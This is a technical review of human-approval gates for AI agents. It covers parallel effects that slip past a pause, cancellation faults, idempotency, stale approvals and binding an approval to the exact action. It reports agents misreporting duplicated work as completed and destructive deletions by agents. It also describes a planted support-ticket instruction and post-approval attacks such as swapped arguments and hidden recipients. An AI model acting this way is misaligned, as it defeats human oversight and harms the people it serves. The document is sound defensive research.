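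The timeout column compares different features. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed partly because it does not let a developer attach its time limit to a tool it could not interrupt. That is a sound design, because the developer learns of the problem while writing the program.

Khan excluded CrewAI from the approval tests because its human-input feature asks for feedback after a tool has run. But CrewAI's documentation also describes hooks, which are developer-written code that runs before a tool call. A hook can block the call, and it can ask a person for an answer in the terminal, which the documentation recommends for approval gates. Developers can therefore use hooks to build a gate that acts before execution, but Khan did not test one, so his table does not show whether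 it would leak.

The cancellation fault also occurs outside frameworks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Crewroom, a desktop program Joshi built for running agents. When he interrupted a 30-second command in its non-interactive mode, Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and took effect in all three attempts. Joshi recommends checking for a stop before every tool start and every new request to the model, and ending any running processes. A stop must also withdraw any approval question still on the screen, because otherwise a person can click "Allow" after the stop and trigger the action.

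### What a workflow engine fixes

Well before AI agents existed, engineers built durable-execution engines so that long-running processes could survive crashes. These engines record the result of every completed action in a journal. After a crash or a long pause, they replay the workflow from the journal without repeating the recorded actions.

Khan ran his tests on Temporal, one of the best-known of these engines. An effect that came before the approval question happened exactly once, even after he shut down the worker process and forced a replay of the full history. Temporal therefore solves the problem of repeated steps.

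Pausing one branch of a run for approval in Temporal does not pause the others. While one branch waited for a person, an action on a parallel branch took effect, and a later rejection could not undo it. Khan does not consider this a broken promise, because nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others. Cancellation worked only for actions that regularly reported back to the engine, since actions receive the order to stop through those reports. An action that never reported back still took effect after the cancellation, and one that overran its deadline still took effect after the timeout. A shop that moved its support agent to Temporal would eliminate the duplicate email but would still need to require approval before the first one.

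### How often do models trigger the leak?

The framework tests show that the leak is possible. It can happen in practice only if a model requests an action that matters and something else in the same response, and the application runs them in parallel.

Khan first measured how often models request a consequential call together with a harmless lookup. He wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o combined the two in 14% of the runs that contained the consequential call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rate depended heavily on the task. In a cleanup task, GPT-4o combined them in 75 of 100 runs. In a transfer task, it never did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 34 of 100.

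He then took three tasks that provoked the pattern and connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow. An effect leaked in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

Every time a model produced the pattern, the consequential action ran despite the approval pause. Khan's workflow made this inevitable by always putting the pause on one branch and the action on the other, so LangGraph ran the action once the model requested it. The 215 runs therefore show how often these models produced the pattern on tasks chosen to provoke it. They do not show LangGraph executing calls that had their own approval gate.

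The pattern was rare on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 responses with a consequential call also included a lookup, but nine, all from GPT-4o, included two or more consequential calls.

That caution seems to come from the tasks as much as from the models. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying a new version and notifying the team, it requested both in a single response in all 500 runs. Such jobs are also common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. An attacker can also get a model to request actions together. An instruction planted in a support ticket made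 GPT-4o do so in 95 of 100 runs, though Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

User reports add little evidence for the leak itself. Khan found 13 public incidents in the issue trackers of three frameworks. Six involved repeated steps, two involved cancellation, and in five the software mixed up parallel approval questions. None describes an effect that went ahead on another branch while a person was deciding. Users may have missed such effects or blamed the tool, but the lack of reports is not evidence that they occurred.

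All these models are older than those in use today. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to how current models group their requests. Deng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and in 300 runs none carried out an action that the user had refused. But obeying refusals cannot prevent a sibling leak, because the email goes out before anyone has refused anything.

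### Wait, leak or ask permission

Khan argues that a framework has only three options when a gate and another effect share a step. The argument rests on two assumptions. Branches of one step can run at the same time and cause effects independently, and a gate pauses only its own branch until the framework returns control to someone who can answer. Then at least one of these must be true:

- **The effects wait.** The framework holds the email until the supervisor has decided about the refund, and so gives up running effects in parallel.
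- **An effect leaks.** The email goes out during the pause.
- **Each effect asks permission.** Just before the email would go out, its tool asks a separate component that keeps a record of the decisions, and the email leaves only if that component releases it. Khan calls this component an admission point.

The proof has three cases. If nothing makes the email wait for the approval decision, it can be sent before the decision is made. If the framework's own scheduler makes it wait, the effects run one after another. If some other mechanism makes it wait, that mechanism is an admission point.

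This is close to true by definition, and Khan presents it as a map of the possible designs, not as an impossibility theorem. It is still useful, because it means that no framework can keep its effects parallel, pause only one branch and guarantee the pause without adding a check somewhere. Khan puts the check outside the framework because one external component can serve several frameworks and does not depend on each of them shipping a fix, but the argument does not show that the check must sit there.

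Three existing systems delay the effects of tool calls in different ways. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, executes a batch of tool calls only after the calls have passed permission checks and confirmation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) allows a destructive call only in a turn that follows the user's confirmation. The agent supplied with τ-bench goes further and keeps only the first tool call of each response.

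*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) looks like an exception because it lets the agent continue with other tasks while an approval is pending, so that one risky operation doesn't block the whole session. Whether this is safe depends on the other tasks. If one of them is to email the customer about the refund, the agent can send that email before the refund is approved unless the email has its own gate.

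Waiting is often the option with the fewest drawbacks. In the refund case, it delays the email by 90 seconds, which the shop would want anyway because the email is true only if the supervisor approves. Lookups can continue in the meantime if the requests themselves disclose nothing sensitive. The application must read the model's whole response before starting any effect, because a call that needs approval may come last. Joshi therefore lets only read-only calls start while the model is still writing. Waiting holds up much more work when a run has many unrelated effects and approvals take days. It also doesn't prevent repeated steps or stop threads that keep running after a cancellation.

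### How SoundGate decides

Khan built an admission point called SoundGate. It is a separate program, and each tool has to ask it for a release before causing an effect. The tool submits three things: the run it belongs to, a key that identifies the intended effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then applies these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released an effect with this run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
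3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the refund case, the refund and the email both arrive marked as needing approval, and SoundGate holds them. The supervisor rejects the refund, and if the agent submits it again, check 3 stops it. If LangGraph repeats a step whose effect SoundGate has already released, check 2 stops the repetition. If someone cancels the run, SoundGate discards everything it is holding for that run, and check 1 stops any thread that submits an effect later.

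The order of the checks matters. Because cancellation comes first, even an approval that arrives afterwards cannot release an effect of a cancelled run.

SoundGate does not pause the run, and it does not track that the email depends on the refund. If the developer marks the email as needing no approval, check 5 releases it while the refund is still waiting, and the customer is promised a refund that the supervisor may still reject. If both need approval, the supervisor has to answer twice and could reject the refund but approve the email by mistake. Cancelling the run after the rejection would prevent that mistake. Making several effects succeed or fail together requires transactions, which SoundGate does not provide.

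When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no effect leaked. SoundGate also stopped every violation he had tried to repair in the six frameworks. To check that it did not block legitimate work, he ran 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval. SoundGate released all 20 consequential actions, with a typical delay of about one millisecond each. Twenty conversations are too few to detect a small effect on the agent's performance, but they show that the software's delay is negligible compared with the time a person takes to approve an action.

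If nobody answers, SoundGate keeps holding the effect. Khan also tested a timer that rejects the effect after a deadline, and a late approval did not reverse the rejection. In OpenClaw, by contrast, a fallback setting can turn a timed-out approval request for a command into an "allow", according to its documentation.

### Idempotency keys

The key in SoundGate's check 2 is an idempotency key, a label for one intended effect. It has to stay the same when the software repeats an attempt and change when the agent intends a new effect. Khan describes three ways to create one. A developer can name the effect, for example "refund" plus the order number. The software can compute the key from the tool's arguments, so that a different amount gives a different key. The software can also use the identifier that the framework assigns to each call, but this works only if the framework keeps that identifier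 when it repeats a step.

A key can be too specific or too general. If every attempt gets a new key, SoundGate treats each attempt as a new effect. It holds a repeated refund for another approval, but it releases a repeated email immediately if emails don't need approval. If the key is made only from the order number, SoundGate would refuse a legitimate second refund for another damaged item in the same order. Keys also apply only within one run, so if two runs of the support agent handle the same complaint, SoundGate treats their refunds as separate effects.

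SoundGate cannot track a request after releasing it. If the payment service's reply gets lost, the agent gets only a timeout. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this situation in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When the service had already acted and only its reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent a second request before the first took effect.

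Li proves that an agent cannot guarantee exactly one refund just by checking the payment service's list of refunds. Suppose the refund request times out at time *t*₀. In one case the service never executes it, and in the other the service executes it δ seconds later. The list lags by λ seconds, so the agent sees the same empty list in both cases until *t*₀ + δ + λ. An agent that always completes the refund in the first case must resend the request by some time *t*₀ + *T*. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, it also resends the request in the second case, and the customer receives two refunds totaling $960.

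If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long before checking, but few services state a maximum. In Li's runs with unpredictable delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour still duplicated the action 16% of the time.

With an idempotency key, the agent can safely retry a refund without knowing whether its first request went through. It sends the refund again with the same key, and the payment service executes at most one request with that key, whichever arrives first. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, with no other change. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when it tried again. The agents' own reports were not a reliable way to detect duplicates, since they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

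SoundGate's key allows an effect to be released only once, so if the network loses a released refund, submitting it to SoundGate again won't get the customer paid. The tool should therefore obtain one release and repeat the payment request under it, with the same payment service key, until the payment service confirms it. The supervisor then has to answer only once, and the payment service's key prevents the repeated requests from paying the customer twice.

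### What the proofs cover

Khan verified SoundGate's decision rules with several formal tools. One proof covers the rules when requests arrive one at a time. A model checker checked every possible order of requests for small numbers of runs and keys, about 75 million distinct states in the largest case, and found no violation. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

These proofs concern a mathematical model of the rules. To compare the model with the actual program, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and the results never differed. This is a strong test, but it doesn't prove that the program matches the model. Another tool examined how the real code behaves when two threads use it at once.

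Random testing had already found a sequence in which SoundGate could release the same effect twice. The model checker then found that a late rejection could mark an effect as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both bugs.

The proofs do not cover the operating system, the network connection or the standard software libraries. They do not guarantee that a held effect will ever get a decision, or that the decision will be good. They also assume that every effect is sent to SoundGate before it runs.

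### One tool outside the gate

That assumption is called complete mediation, and one forgotten tool breaks it. Suppose the shop's developer connects the refund tool to SoundGate but forgets the email tool. The email then bypasses SoundGate and still goes out during the pause, as it did before. No error appears, and the proofs remain correct because they never covered that email.

Connecting a tool to the gate takes about 20 lines of code, but finding every tool that needs connecting is harder, especially in a large system. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for calls that bypass the gate, but it misses calls that the software assembles while running and calls inside other companies' libraries. Models can also call tools that do not exist, as Llama 3.3 did in 117 of 1,000 runs. An application that tries to execute these unknown names would let the model bypass the gate.

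If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, the operating system can block the tool's network access. Khan restricted the tools' network access so that they could reach only SoundGate. An unconnected email tool then fails with a network error the first time anyone uses it, so no email bypasses SoundGate, and the developer can see the mistake and fix it. He ran the five Python frameworks under this restriction, and SoundGate's repairs still worked. However, his test effects needed no outside service. A real shop would also need a permitted route for released refunds to reach the payment service.

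Network rules would have stopped the PocketOS agent, whose deletion was sent to Railway as a web request, but not the Claude Code cleanup script, which deleted files on the developer's own disk. To stop a script like that, the operating system also has to limit which files a tool can change. Khan demonstrates such limits on Linux but built no equivalent for Windows, which Craig's project used.

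## What if the world changes between approval and action?

Even a gate that holds every effect until the supervisor answers can release a refund that is no longer right, because the facts behind it can change in the meantime. In the refund case, the shop could pay the same customer twice like this:

1. At 0 seconds, the agent reads the order record, which is at version 7 and shows no refund.
2. At 10 seconds, the model finishes reasoning, and the supervisor sees a request to refund $480.
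3. At 50 seconds, a colleague who has the customer on the phone refunds the order. The record moves to version 8.
4. At 100 seconds, the supervisor approves the request.
5. The software issues the second refund, and the customer now has $960.

The supervisor judged the request correctly from what was on the screen, and the colleague had no reason to look for a pending request. An idempotency key would not have helped, because the colleague's refund was a separate effect with a different key.

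The risky period is longer than the supervisor's 90 seconds. It begins when the agent reads the record and ends when the refund commits, so it includes the model's reasoning and any delay after the supervisor's answer.

In five of the 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected for three agent products, the software still accepted an approval after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the action that the software carried out. All of these flaws have since been fixed.

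### How long the window is

In the classic Unix time-of-check to time-of-use bug, the gap between the check and the use is usually well under a millisecond. With an AI agent, the gap also includes the time the model takes to reason, and an approval gate adds the time a person takes to respond.

The model's part of the delay usually lasts seconds. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its next action, over ten tasks. The agent in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) was faster, typically reacting in 567 to 730 milliseconds.

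The person's part is harder to measure, but code review gives a rough idea. Coding agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project merges or closes. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that accepted changes from OpenAI's Codex closed after a median of 18 minutes and those from GitHub Copilot after 17.2 hours. For changes written by people, the median was 3.9 hours. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covered only agents' performance fixes and found medians of 1.2 hours for merged fixes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. The slower rejections matter less here because an outdated rejection doesn't let an action through.

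These figures include merges that no person considered. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent changes were merged within six minutes, and the records do not show whether a person or a bot merged them. For merged changes that had received a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours.

Software often sets no limit on how long an agent waits for approval. Joshi reports that four of five tested harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools, wait indefinitely. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes waits of hours, days or longer as a feature, because the paused agent uses no computing power. Operators may also see little reason to hurry. In 7 of the 20 deployments that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined closely, people reviewed the agent's work with relaxed timing.

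Joshi describes a trade-off between refusing a request automatically after a timeout and waiting indefinitely for an answer. Automatic refusal keeps the run from stalling, but it takes the decision away from the person. Waiting leaves the decision to the person, but the run can stall, and the longer the wait, the more likely the facts behind the request are to be out of date.

### The arithmetic of waiting

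Suppose that the facts relevant to a refund change at random, on average λ times an hour, and that *t* hours pass between reading them and paying. Divide *t* into *n* short slices. The chance of a change in one slice is about λ*t*/*n*, so the chance of no change in any slice is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*), which gives:

P(at least one change) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

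If a relevant fact changes twice an hour on average, the results are:

| Time between reading and acting | Chance of a change |
|---|---|
| 6.5 seconds (the desktop agent's average) | 0.4% |
| 30 seconds | 1.7% |
| 100 seconds (the refund case) | 5.4% |
| 18 minutes (accepted Codex changes) | 45% |
| 2.2 hours (merged changes with a review or comment) | 98.8% |
| 4 hours | 99.97% |

For short waits, the risk of a change is roughly proportional to the delay, so halving the delay roughly halves the risk. Halving a long wait barely reduces the risk, and cutting four hours to two still leaves a 98% chance of a change.

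A faster model makes little difference once a person is involved. If the model in the refund case needed 0.6 seconds instead of 10, the risk would fall only from 5.4% to 4.9%.

A typical approval time can also understate the risk. Suppose nine out of ten refunds are approved in 100 seconds and the tenth waits 16 hours overnight. The median is 100 seconds, which suggests a risk of 5%. But the slow request is almost certain to be out of date, so the average risk is about 15%, and two-thirds of it comes from the slow request. An operator therefore needs the whole range of approval times. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* already lists approval latency among the evidence to collect on whether human approval is effective, and the same records would supply the delays for this calculation.

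The formula can also be turned around to find the longest delay that keeps the risk below a chosen level *p*:

*t* = −ln(1 − *p*) / λ

To keep the risk that an order changes between approval and action to 1%, an agent has to act within 18 seconds if the order changes twice an hour on average, and within about seven hours if it changes once a month. A one-hour expiry rule for both would be much too long for the first order and needlessly strict for the second.

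The sample code in Cloudflare's guide checks only that an expense amount is positive, waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the expense without checking again. The amount will still be positive a week later, but a developer who copies the pattern might check the remaining budget before the wait and not after it. If the budget changes in a relevant way once a month on average, there is a 21% chance that it does so during a seven-day wait.

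The formula assumes that changes happen independently and at a steady rate, which is often wrong. A customer who writes to the support agent about a broken order may also phone the shop. The colleague is then most likely to change the order while a request is pending, so the average rate understates the risk. It overstates the risk at night, when nobody is working on orders.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

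The rate λ should count only changes that would make the action wrong. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent preparing to promote a data snapshot to official use. Updating an audit field changes the record but leaves the promotion safe, while a failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

They tested the difference on a real database. Scripted agents read a record, paused for 0.3 seconds and then wrote to it without any check, while 16 other programs changed records at random moments. When 10% of those changes were harmless, the record changed before the write in 74% of attempts, and 66% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write. When half were harmless, the record changed in 72% of attempts, but only 38.5% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write. Multiplying the share of attempts in which the record changed by the share of harmful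 changes gives 67% and 36%, close to the measured unsafe write rates. An operator can adjust λ in the same way. If an order changes twice an hour but only half of the changes affect the refund, λ is 1 per hour.

In another of their tests, a check that ignored this distinction and reacted to any new version of the record stopped the action in 80% of the cases where the change was harmless.

A relevant change can also happen outside the record the person approved. *Keeping master green at scale* (2019), a summary of a paper on software delivery at Uber, describes code changes that each pass their own tests but conflict when engineers combine them. Even if nobody edits a release after a reviewer approves it, it can still fail because another release went out first.

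### Shortening the gap between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of this fault in language-model agents. Almost a year later, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed only one other paper on it.

TOCTOU-Bench draws on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools. It leaves out tasks designed for attacks with planted instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, since the fault needs a check and a later use. Its creators marked 56 of the remaining 66 tasks by hand as vulnerable because one call reads something and a later call assumes it has not changed. The label means that a change between the two calls could cause harm, but it does not measure how often such changes happen.

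They then tried three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| State monitoring | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and the software stops the agent and alerts the user when such a pair comes up | It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
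| Tool fusing | The software combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model no longer reasons between the two calls | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three tasks out of 66. The gap between the calls shrank by 95%.

Lilienthal and Hong give reasons why the first two methods had weak results. The tasks were so explicit that rewording them rarely changed which tools the agent needed. The monitor judged pairs of tools only by their descriptions, while the researchers had also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. The monitor's misses also limit the third method, because the software fuses only the pairs that the monitor identifies.

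The 12% starting point is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66. The 12% may count only the runs that the monitor flagged. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, many of the remaining runs were also vulnerable, and the 8% greatly understates the remaining risk.

Of the three methods, tool fusing had by far the largest effect, but it can't shorten the wait for a person. A tool that read the order and paid the refund in one step would leave the supervisor no time to decide. The shop could fuse just the steps that follow approval, using a tool that rereads the order and immediately pays the refund if none has been made. The developer has to write that condition into the tool, because the model no longer gets the result of the first call before the second one runs.

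### Checking a web page just before acting

Some agents work through a browser, clicking and typing on pages that keep changing while the model reasons. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied ten popular open-source agents that can do this. They define the fault by what an action refers to. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the page element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The fault occurs when the page changes between check and use, and

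Bind(*a*, *s*_check) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_use)

The agent then carries out the action it planned, but on a different target or under different conditions.

The DynWeb benchmark has nine constructed test pages, and the researchers added five cases on real websites. The cases cover changes in layout, changes in data such as prices or stock, and steps that expire, such as entering a one-time code. In one case, the user allows a purchase at up to $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding.

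Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three handled every layout change but failed everything else. Those three identify a button by its place in the page's code, so they still find the right button after the layout shifts, while the seven click on a position on the screen. Identifying the button by its place in the code doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price next to it changes.

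Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents that had failed every case. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent observes the page, the software starts recording changes to its structure, text and layout.
2. The model chooses an action while the recording continues.
3. Immediately before the action, the software looks at the record.
4. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user.

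They ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the fault appeared in every case, even when the prompt warned the model to watch for page changes. With the check, it never appeared. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. In a stress test with changes timed to hit this gap, two or three attempts in 1,000 succeeded. If accidental changes happen twice an hour, the chance of one falling in the gap is about 1 in 14,000 for any one action.

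This protection can cause false alarms because many websites constantly refresh advertisements and other small elements. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such harmless updates can cause needless pauses. They measured how many faults the check stopped and how much delay it added, but not how many legitimate tasks it interrupted.

False alarms would be a bigger problem with a human approver. If some part of a page changes every 30 seconds on average, an agent that reasons for 5 seconds has an 85% chance of finding the page unchanged. A supervisor who takes 90 seconds has a 5% chance, so the software would cancel almost every approved action. With waits that long, the check has to ignore changes that don't matter to the decision.

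The recording can also miss facts that matter because it covers only the page as the browser shows it. If the shop's order page does not update itself, the colleague's refund will not appear in the recording, and the software has to query the order database again to find it.

### How long an approval stays valid

Software can estimate how long an approval will stay valid instead of checking the facts again. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) tried this in simulations of systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network that changes its own radio settings. They envision a controller that proposes a change and a language model that approves or rejects it while the system keeps running.

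To measure how often approvals expire, they kept each approved action fixed and judged it again eight simulator steps later. If a system adjusts itself every quarter of a second, eight steps are two seconds. They counted only approvals that had been correct when given:

| Simulated system | Approvals expired after eight steps | With a validity horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
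| Cloud resource management | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatching | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The validity horizon estimates how many steps an approval will last:

horizon = distance to the limit / recent average change per step

Suppose the sensor network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its data packets and currently loses 6%. If the loss rate has recently changed by an average of half a percentage point per step, it could reach the limit in 4 / 0.5 = 8 steps, so the software accepts the approval for up to eight steps. If the average change is a full point per step, the approval lasts only four. After it expires, the system uses a fallback chosen in advance. The latest change has a weight of 10% in the average, which limits the influence of a single jump. A fixed maximum limits how long an approval can last when the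 system is very stable.

This is an estimate, not a guarantee, because a sudden jump can cross the limit before the horizon ends. A low expiry rate could also mean that the software refuses nearly everything. Shraga and colleagues checked for this only in the sensor network. There, the system's average score was −960 both with and without the horizon, which adapts the deadline to the situation, but fell to −1,200 when all approvals had the same fixed deadline.

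Their results also show that an approval's age does not always predict whether it is still valid. They compared each verdict with the one the same rule would give later, counting changes in both directions. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network and the cloud system, it was already about 48% after one step and hardly rose after that. A fact that quickly switches back and forth would produce this pattern. If it switches at random at rate λ in both directions, the chance that it differs from its starting state after time *t* is ½(1 − e^(−2λ*t*)), which levels off at 50%. A refund is different because an order the colleague has refunded normally stays refunded.

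### What applies to human approvers

*Approved Too Late* is about approval by language models, but its main test used a fixed rule as the approver, so that every approval was correct at first and only the passage of time could make it wrong. Four language models were audited separately. In the sensor network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the models' approvals were invalid eight steps later, but some of those had been wrong from the start.

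The main test doesn't involve the approver's judgement, so its central finding applies to people too. A correct approval can expire no matter who gives it, and how quickly depends on the system and the delay. Shraga and colleagues draw the same conclusion for any approver that answers with a delay. They propose that every approval include the facts and action it covers, the time of those facts, a rule for when it expires, and a fallback.

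The percentages do not apply directly to human approval, because they describe simulated systems over eight steps. A system that adjusts itself every quarter of a second would take 360 steps while a supervisor spent 90 seconds deciding.

The horizon formula applies here only to quantities that change gradually. Suppose a manager approves a purchase on condition that the price stays below $600. If the price is $580 and has been moving by about $2 a minute, the formula sets a deadline of ten minutes, which is reasonable. It can't set a deadline for the refund, because an order is either refunded or not, so there is no distance to the limit. Even if nobody has touched the order for a week, the colleague could refund it without warning.

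The fallback also differs. A simulated controller can return to an earlier setting without anyone's attention. With a human approver, the obvious fallback is to ask again, but the facts can change during the second wait too. If every relevant change cancels the approval, the supervisor has to answer e^(λ*t*) times on average before one approval is still valid at the end of its wait. At two changes an hour, a supervisor who needs 100 seconds has to answer 1.06 times on average, one who needs 18 minutes 1.8 times, and one who needs four hours almost 3,000 times. Asking again is practical only when people answer quickly. When approvals are slow, the supervisor needs to approve an action with a condition that the software can test when it pays, such as "refund $480 if nobody has refunded this order yet".

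## Does the approval cover what is executed?

An approval can fail even if nothing changes while the person decides. Suppose the approval screen shows only "Refund the order", but the agent's request sends the $480 to an account that isn't the customer's. The supervisor agrees to refund the customer, but the software pays someone else. Rereading the order before the payment would not reveal the mismatch, because the order is still at version 7.

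To prevent this, the system has to show the supervisor the action it will execute, and then execute only that action. The second requirement is called effect binding, which ties an approval to one exact action, including its target, arguments and content.

### Seventeen fixed flaws

The 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected are notices in which vendors describe a security flaw and the version that fixes it. Under rules set before reading them, each had to name an approval or similar permission and a lasting effect outside its scope. The rules excluded forged approvals and actions that ran with no approval at all. Five examples show what went wrong:

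| Product | The person approved | The software executed | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command shown on the screen | The command with arguments that the screen left out | Shows all the arguments |
| OpenClaw | A run on one machine | The run on another machine | Checks that the two machines match |
| OpenClaw | One exact command | The same program with other arguments | Keeps the arguments in the "Allow Always" permission |
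| Claude Code | A plugin at one fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | Checks that the downloaded version is the approved one |
| OpenClaw | A script | The same script after someone had rewritten it | Compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval |

Only the last example is one of the five advisories in which something changed after the approval. Vendors gave four of those five the catalogue number for time-of-check to time-of-use faults, but gave it to none of the 12 in which the approval never covered the action. A developer who looks only for race conditions would therefore miss the larger group.

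Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is across products. They do show how it recurs within one product, where separate fixes added the arguments, the working directory, the target machine and the environment settings to what OpenClaw records or compares. A developer who binds the approval to the whole action from the start doesn't have to discover these omissions one at a time.

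### How to bind an approval to one action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that binds whole actions. It runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot control. With ASU, the refund would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends its refund request to the gateway, which rewrites it in a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each action. The gateway puts the fields in a fixed order, for example, and writes email addresses in lower case.
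2. The gateway stores this version and generates the approval card from it.
3. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the stored request.
4. The supervisor approves on a phone, which signs a message containing the digest, the identifier of this approval and a random number that prevents reuse.
5. When the agent asks for the result, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored request. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs, the gateway refuses.

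In symbols, let C(*a*) be the canonical form of action *a*, and let H compute the digest. After the supervisor approves *a*, the gateway accepts a later request *a*′ only if

H(C(*a*′)) = H(C(*a*))

The method assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same digest, so matching digests mean that C(*a*′) = C(*a*). The protection then depends on the canonical form. If the form left out the account number, refunds to two different accounts would have the same digest, and the gateway would accept either. If it treated 480 and 480.0 as different amounts, the gateway would refuse correct refunds, which is inconvenient but safe. Kodathala and colleagues found a mild case of this second problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, where three of five sample decimals would get a different digest in a checker written in another programming language.

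The request also has to name a specific target. If the agent asks to refund "the customer's latest order" and the customer then places another order, the text and its digest stay the same but the refund goes to a different order. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes this problem for aliases, default arguments and database queries that run again. Its remedy, a wrapper called EffectGuard, does a trial run of risky actions. Lecture slides from UT Austin give an example of a highly specific action, publishing a make-up quiz. It names the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times, and includes a digest of the questions and the condition that there have been no attempts so far.

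Kodathala and colleagues tested four attacks that take place after a person has approved an action: changing the arguments, reusing an approval that has already been used, extending an approval to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval was tied only to a run or a session, and none succeeded against ASU. They expected this result because an approval that isn't tied to a specific action can be used for any action.

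They also checked agent frameworks and similar software for this weakness. Of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this, three kept the approved action fixed, one did so partially, and four allowed the arguments to change after approval. When LangGraph resumes a saved run, for example, it executes whatever arguments the run contains at that point. The OpenAI Agents SDK, by contrast, rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ from the approved ones.

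### Who describes the action to the person

Binding doesn't help if the supervisor approves the wrong action. If the agent writes "Refund $480 to the customer" above a request that names another account, and the supervisor approves it, the gateway will send the refund to that other account.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property consent integrity and defines it by four conditions:

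- A trusted component generates the description from the action itself, without relying on the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data goes or what the action destroys.
- The question and the answer travel over a channel that the agent cannot alter or use to answer for the person.
- No other action runs under the approval.

Weng's prototype generates descriptions of commands and binds approvals to them. It assumes that the channel is secure and that every action passes through the gate.

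Kodathala and colleagues measured how much approvers' decisions depend on the description they see. In one test, the user asked for a report to be emailed to a manager, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that was generated from the agent's request and listed both recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% of the time when shown the cards.

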